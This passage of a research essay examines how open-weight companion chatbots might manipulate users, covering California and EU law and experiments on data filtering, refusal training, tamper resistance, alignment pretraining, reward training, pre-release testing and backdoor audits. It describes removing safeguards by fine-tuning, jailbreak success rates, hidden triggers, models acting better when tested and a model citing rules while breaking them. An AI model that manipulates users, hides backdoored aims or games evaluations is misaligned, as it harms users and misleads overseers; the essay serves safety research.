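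If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, the law also requires it to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Nobody has this duty when the model runs on a home computer, and the child could delete the conversations first.

Whether a self-hosted model has an operator depends on how the user got it. The law defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, and a companion chatbot as a system with a natural-language interface that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. A company that sells a companion app with a model inside would probably qualify even if the model runs on the customer's phone. Someone who publishes only a file of weights has a good argument that the file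 has no interface. A company that makes only the interface can argue that it didn't supply a model. If the user combined the two, there may be no operator except the user. Read literally, the definition might also include a father who sets up a model on the family server for his daughter. The law doesn't mention open-weight or self-hosted models, so courts may have to settle these cases.

Hubs will have one narrow duty in California. From January 2027, they may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that omits the disclosures state law requires in its output, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These disclosures help people recognise AI-generated content, so they wouldn't help someone who already knows the companion is an AI. But the rule establishes that a state can make a hub responsible for the files it offers.

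In the European Union, most of the relevant duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the model. Tse and colleagues explain that providers of open models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The small models that people run at home are unlikely to be in this group. Even a provider that must report incidents can't report one on a private computer unless someone tells the provider about it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice allows for this difficulty. Özcan and colleagues say that it encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

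A person who modifies a model can become its provider only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning a companion on old chats almost certainly doesn't change the model that much. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also exempts purely personal use from its duties on people who use AI systems. The Act does ban systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. That ban could apply to an uploader who built a companion to manipulate people, but enforcing it would require identifying the uploader.

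### Does open release add to the risk?

Researchers agree that developers lose control when they release weights, but disagree about how much additional harm follows. Casper and colleagues emphasise that people can use open-weight models without oversight and that copies spread irreversibly. Tse and colleagues agree and cite their paper, but leave loss of control out of their risk analysis because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

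Despite this omission, the framework still addresses much of the cultivation problem. It covers misuse, which includes an uploader training a manipulative companion, and accidents, which include a user weakening a model by fine-tuning it. It also adopts an accompanying document's limits on harmful manipulation. It mainly leaves out models that manipulate people in pursuit of their own aims, the case for which the evidence is weakest.

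Still, the lack of evidence should offer little reassurance. Tse and colleagues write that developers can't monitor released models or detect patterns of abuse, so they would rarely learn of harm on home computers. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, also releases open-weight models and has an interest in the answer.

One argument that a new open model adds little risk is that similar models are already available. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology, and found that existing open models came close to matching it on most tests without that training. But the company ran its worst-case tests only on biological, chemical and cyber risks. A similar comparison for manipulation would have to test whether a new model wins people's trust or encourages them more effectively than the models they already have. Tse and colleagues also point out that small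 increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

The difference may be larger for a user choosing between a hosted and a local model. In tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 discouraged violence far more often than the small Qwen model that fits on a home computer. This gap comes from the models themselves, so it would exist even if hosted services had no filters or staff. It suggests that a user who moves to a local model can lose more than the provider's oversight, though it doesn't show that Qwen users commit more violence.

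### The case for private use

Despite these risks, running a model locally benefits many people who will never have a harmful relationship with one. Some, such as doctors with patient records, have to keep sensitive information on their own premises. Others have no reliable internet connection. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory, and argues that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. Others may want to write about a failing marriage without leaving a copy with a company, particularly after a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations in a dispute that had nothing to do with the people who wrote them.

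Open weights also help researchers study manipulation. Kirk and colleagues needed access to a model's internal calculations to make it more or less friendly. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers examine a system close to the best then available.

These benefits limit which protections make sense on a home computer. A runner that reported worrying chats to its developer would restore much of a hosted service's oversight, but it would remove many people's reason for self-hosting, and they could switch to another runner the same day. A time limit or filter that works on the device and reports to nobody avoids this problem, as does a monitor that warns one person the user has chosen.

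## Experiments on protections built into the weights

A filter on a home computer protects only the people who leave it on, whereas whatever a developer trains into the weights is included in every copy. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse some requests, keep a consistent character, or resist tampering. They can also examine the model before release, while they can still fix it.

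Many users run a downloaded model unchanged, some fine-tune it with no ill intent, as in the Luca guide, and a few deliberately remove its safeguards. A protection can hold up well in one of these situations and fail completely in another, so researchers need to test each separately. Most victims of cultivation would probably have an unmodified model or one they had fine-tuned themselves. Deliberate removal matters mainly when somebody else altered the model before the victim downloaded it, or when a companion has persuaded its user to remove the safeguards.

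### Filtering the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. If the developer first removes every document about a dangerous subject, the model should never learn that subject, so nobody could unlock the knowledge later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons.

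The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The strictest filter was a program that deleted every document containing at least two specialist terms from a list, which removed more than 8% of the collection. Late in pretraining, a milder filter used a second program to keep documents that only looked suspicious. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

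Before any modification, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the filtered subject, they did no better than chance as long as the test didn't show them a list of possible answers. Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. In the original version of the test on this subject, always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%.

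Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject that had been filtered out. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues then tried hostile fine-tuning on scientific text about the filtered subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (individual adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier protections had lasted less than a tenth as long.

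This is a big improvement, but a determined person could still get past it. The hostile training took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and someone with that equipment could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect that finding good training material would be harder, since the research datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no model withstood an attack that combined supplied text with further training.

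OpenAI had much less success with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had no visible effect.

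The two results are compatible. Half of a large collection may still contain nearly every important fact several times, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject. A larger model may also learn a fact from fewer repetitions. The gpt-oss comparison is also less controlled, because its two models may have differed in many other ways, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* shared a design and differed mainly in their data.

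### Why filtering can't remove manipulation

After reviewing this research, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can provide lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simpler propensities such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues found the same limit when they tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful text. These models did not consistently resist later fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

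O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, and that a model that has never read them can't work out the missing facts. Being rude or going along with a bad idea, they suggest, requires no special facts, so there is no small set of documents to remove. This explanation fits the results so far.

Cultivation is a propensity of this kind. It combines noticing that someone is lonely, remembering what they care about, sympathising, praising and making suggestions. Filtering out examples of these behaviours would remove most novels, advice columns and letters between friends, and leave a model useless to a widower who wanted company or a manager who had to give someone bad news. A model trained without any examples of manipulation might also be worse at avoiding it. Two teams that filtered out toxic text found that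 their models were sometimes easier to trick, and suggested that a model needs to understand bad behaviour to resist it.

Most of the facts a cultivating model needs are about the user, and developers can't filter them out because the user types them into the chat.

So a developer who wants to prevent cultivation has to leave the model's social skills in place and change how it tends to use them. A changed tendency is harder to test for than missing knowledge, and probably easier to undo.

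### Training a model to refuse and to resist tampering

Developers usually change how a model tends to behave by fine-tuning it, after pretraining, on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals last in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning full and convincing help.

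Some models offered little protection to begin with. The unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64. It belongs to the same family as the model Giorgi hoped to turn into a GPT-4o-like assistant.

Fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 afterwards. These results probably exaggerate the damage a typical home user would do by accident, because the researchers tried many training settings and reported those that produced the most harmful answers.

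Deliberately removing the protections worked on every model. Each scored above 0.74 in at least one attack, even though the researchers counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general test. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were no harder to alter. Wallace and colleagues similarly produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and was as capable as before.

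Tamper-resistant training is supposed to prevent this. During training, a developer might, for example, simulate attempts to remove the safeguards and adjust the weights so that those attempts fail. In TamperBench, most such methods made almost no difference to deliberate removal. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst score of a Llama model by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Casper and colleagues had earlier found that the inventors of a defence often report that it survives thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that the best defences have lasted only several hundred when other teams tested them.

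Defences did better against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. Booster, a method that Hossain and colleagues first tuned against this attack, cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut the score of one Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. A home user's exported chats may look a bit like the training data in this weaker attack, with a few bad conversations among thousands of innocent ones. A defence that experts can easily defeat might therefore still help somebody rebuilding an old companion. Nobody seems to have tested this with real chats.

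Refusals are also a poor measure of protection against cultivation, as the warmth experiments showed. An uploader who wanted to make a manipulative companion might not need to remove any refusals. To stop that uploader, a tamper-resistant model would have to resist training that makes it warmer and more personal, which many honest developers also want to do.

### Shaping values earlier in training

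Refusals may be easy to remove because developers add them late in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, whereas behaviour learned in pretraining lasts much better. If that is right, developers might be able to protect a propensity by shaping it earlier.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. The researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the total, to the pretraining data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. These included news stories, research papers and science fiction in which an AI faced a difficult choice and behaved well. The researchers then described situations involving, for example, deception, flattery or the pursuit of power, and had the model choose between a good and a bad action.

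A model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the invented documents. On questions the documents were not written to match, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Deleting text about AI from the training data helped less, with rates of 31% and 22% on the two sets of questions. This fits the idea that a model needs examples of bad behaviour in its training data to learn to avoid it, since many of the invented documents showed an AI considering the wrong choice before rejecting it.

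The advantage remained after the usual training that turns a model into a chat assistant. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well, so a developer may not have to start from scratch.

These were small models answering one question at a time, and choosing the honest one of two options is very different from treating a lonely person well for six months. The documents also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

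### Whether the values survive a user's fine-tuning

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a test that resembles a home user adding another round of training after the developer has finished. Researchers fine-tuned several models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. All of the models then did worse on tests of their values, but those that had learned the values from the start of pretraining still scored higher than the rest. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-32B and reports that harmless fine-tuning eroded a trained-in behaviour more slowly in the version that had also been trained on documents about the behaviour before its chat training.

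Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) was much more fragile. In the chemistry test, the jailbreak success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training in good values gave no clear protection. But mixing 3,000 examples from the original safety training into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%.

Programs for fine-tuning at home could do this by default. At the same ratio, the 16,050 conversations in the Luca guide would need about 800 safety examples, which a developer could publish with the weights. This may not be enough for every chat history. An old companion's replies may contain a lot of flattery, which chemistry lessons don't encourage, and far larger amounts of safety data did little to stop the manipulation that Williams and colleagues studied.

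*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how little contrary data can be enough to undo such a protection. The models acted as dispatchers in an invented world, choosing crews for trading ships. During midtraining, the stage between pretraining and chat training, the researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about a charter that tells dispatchers to share work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When they later made fairness and profit conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

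They repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) so that the correct answer was the profitable choice instead of the fair one. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

At the same proportion, about 320 bad conversations could spoil a training set the size of Luca's. That probably overstates the risk, because the other 98% of the dispatch examples fitted both motives equally well, and only the bad examples favored one over the other. A real chat history would also contain conversations in which the old model disagreed with the user or suggested calling a friend. But when Baines and colleagues tried a mixture with 10% of examples on each side, the trained-in motives still weakened. A user who disliked the disagreements and deleted them before training would bring the data closer to the 2% experiment.

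The charter had seven rules, and in one version the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter, so reading about a rule helped, but not reliably. This matters for cultivation, which is so varied that a developer can't demonstrate every way of turning a person against their family. Some forms of manipulation will always be missing from the fine-tuning examples.

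Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, in a simple invented setting, and say that leading companies may have better methods. They cite work at Anthropic in which the benefits survived later training, but also work at OpenAI in which the benefits mostly disappeared when the model learned to reason.

### Rewarding good behaviour

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different approach in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. For 5% of this training, the researchers rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and protecting people's ability to decide for themselves. The model then did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of good behaviour. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness,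 they found no significant improvement on a representative set of tests, which suggests that what a developer rewards matters more than which conversations it uses.

One of the 53 tests covers something close to cultivation: how a model handles users who rely on it emotionally in an unhealthy way. The score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000, but the model's refusal rate in the tests of emotional reliance also rose by 33 percentage points. A refusal may be the right answer to some of these messages, but a lonely person who keeps getting refusals can download a friendlier model.

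The trained model was also harder to corrupt with a system prompt. Under instructions to give bad medical guidance, the comparison model's average score on health tests fell by 0.25 and the trained model's by 0.12. Both still responded normally to instructions that encouraged good behaviour. This resistance is useful against an uploader who adds a manipulative system prompt to an otherwise unmodified model.

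Finally, the researchers fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. The rewarded model got worse at medicine, but its scores on three broader tests of good behaviour fell by 0.26 less on average than those of a model without the reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Their comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding good traits from that of extensive reinforcement learning of any kind.

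| Protection | Unmodified model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out a technical subject (O'Brien and colleagues) | Knows little about the subject | No change | Lasts for 10,000 steps |
| Training to refuse (Hossain and colleagues) | Varies a lot between models | Weaker | Fails on every model |
| Good examples in pretraining (Tice and colleagues) | Far fewer bad choices | Benefit persists | No protection from emergent misalignment |
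| Rewarding good traits (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | Better on 44 of 53 tests | Not reported | Less of the wider damage |

The two middle columns are the most relevant to cultivation, and the methods in the bottom two rows look fairly promising in those columns. A developer could combine the two methods, since one is applied before chat training and the other after it.

Making a character durable is not always good. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a method for training a model to have a particular character, and tests how well that character holds up when the model is instructed, for example, to answer like an ordinary helpful assistant. A developer would want an honest, kind companion to keep its character despite such instructions. Someone distributing a possessive companion would want the same, because the user's family then couldn't fix it by rewriting the system prompt.

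### Testing for manipulation before release

Because nobody can take back released weights, Tse and colleagues argue that developers should be more cautious with open models and act at lower levels of measured danger.

OpenAI accepts that such testing should include versions a malicious person might make. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Those tests assumed a skilled attacker with more than a million dollars to spend on computing, and they did not cover manipulation.

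The equivalent tests for manipulation would cost far less, because they imitate someone with a gaming computer and a folder of old chats. A developer could fine-tune one copy of the model on warm replies and another on companion conversations donated by users. A third copy could learn from the approval of simulated users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The developer would then give all three copies the same tests as the original model. The first two represent what well-meaning users are likely to do, and the third gives some idea of what a malicious uploader could achieve.

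The tests would also need to be much longer than the existing ones on simulated users, which stop after a few dozen turns. Each test would simulate several months of conversation with one user, including breaks, new chats and a memory file. Some of the simulated users should be isolated, angry or easily flattered. The tester would record when the model first encouraged secrecy or criticised a relative, whether it suggested talking to someone else, and how it responded when the user tried to leave.

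Models may behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. To check for this, Jagadeesh and colleagues included 16 tests based on conversations with real users. Their model did better than the comparison model on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for all 53 tests. Some of the improvement in artificial tests may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

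Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages. The developer first hosts it for a limited group, watches for problems, and publishes the weights only later. This would suit a harm that takes weeks to appear. At OpenAI's estimated rate for ChatGPT, about 70 of every 100,000 users would show possible signs of mania or psychosis each week, enough cases for a developer to compare the new model with an older one. Participants would have to agree to let the company study their conversations, so the people who most want privacy would be missing.

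### Searching for hidden aims and triggers

Someone may have trained a model to behave well until a particular word or situation comes up. Researchers call this a backdoor, and the word or situation that activates it is the trigger. For example, someone who wants one company's secrets could upload a companion model that changes its behaviour only when the user mentions working there.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a hidden trigger. If the trigger comes up in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The tester would still have to notice something wrong with the reply, which might only be a friendly question about the user's job.

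Asking a model about its aims reveals little about whether its behaviour has changed. Baines and colleagues questioned the dispatcher model in ordinary chats after the 2% of contrary examples had changed its behaviour. It knew the charter as well as the version that still followed the charter did, and was about as likely to say that it preferred rules to profit. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning, then chose the profitable crew anyway. A companion could likewise say that it wants its user to have plenty of friends while discouraging every friendship the user mentions.

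Auditors can investigate a model more thoroughly when they have its weights. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 Anthropic exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and the exercise tested only one model with one aim. Outside auditors also rarely have the training data, because most developers of open-weight models don't publish it.

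An auditor with the weights can inspect the model's internal calculations while it talks to a user, fine-tune a copy to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns, and run any number of conversations without the developer knowing. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, which is an advantage over hosted models, but most auditors get the weights only on the day of release. A developer could give a few independent teams the weights and the training data a month earlier.

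Altered models from unknown uploaders are a better target for outside audits, because an auditor can compare them with the original. Casper and colleagues describe methods that can use a model's weights to identify which model it was derived from. A model hub could use these methods to find the parent of a popular companion model, then give both models the same long conversations with the same simulated users. A difference between the two would show the hub which of its many thousands of models a person should look at first, though it would not prove that the uploader had bad intentions, since any fine-tuning changes a model.
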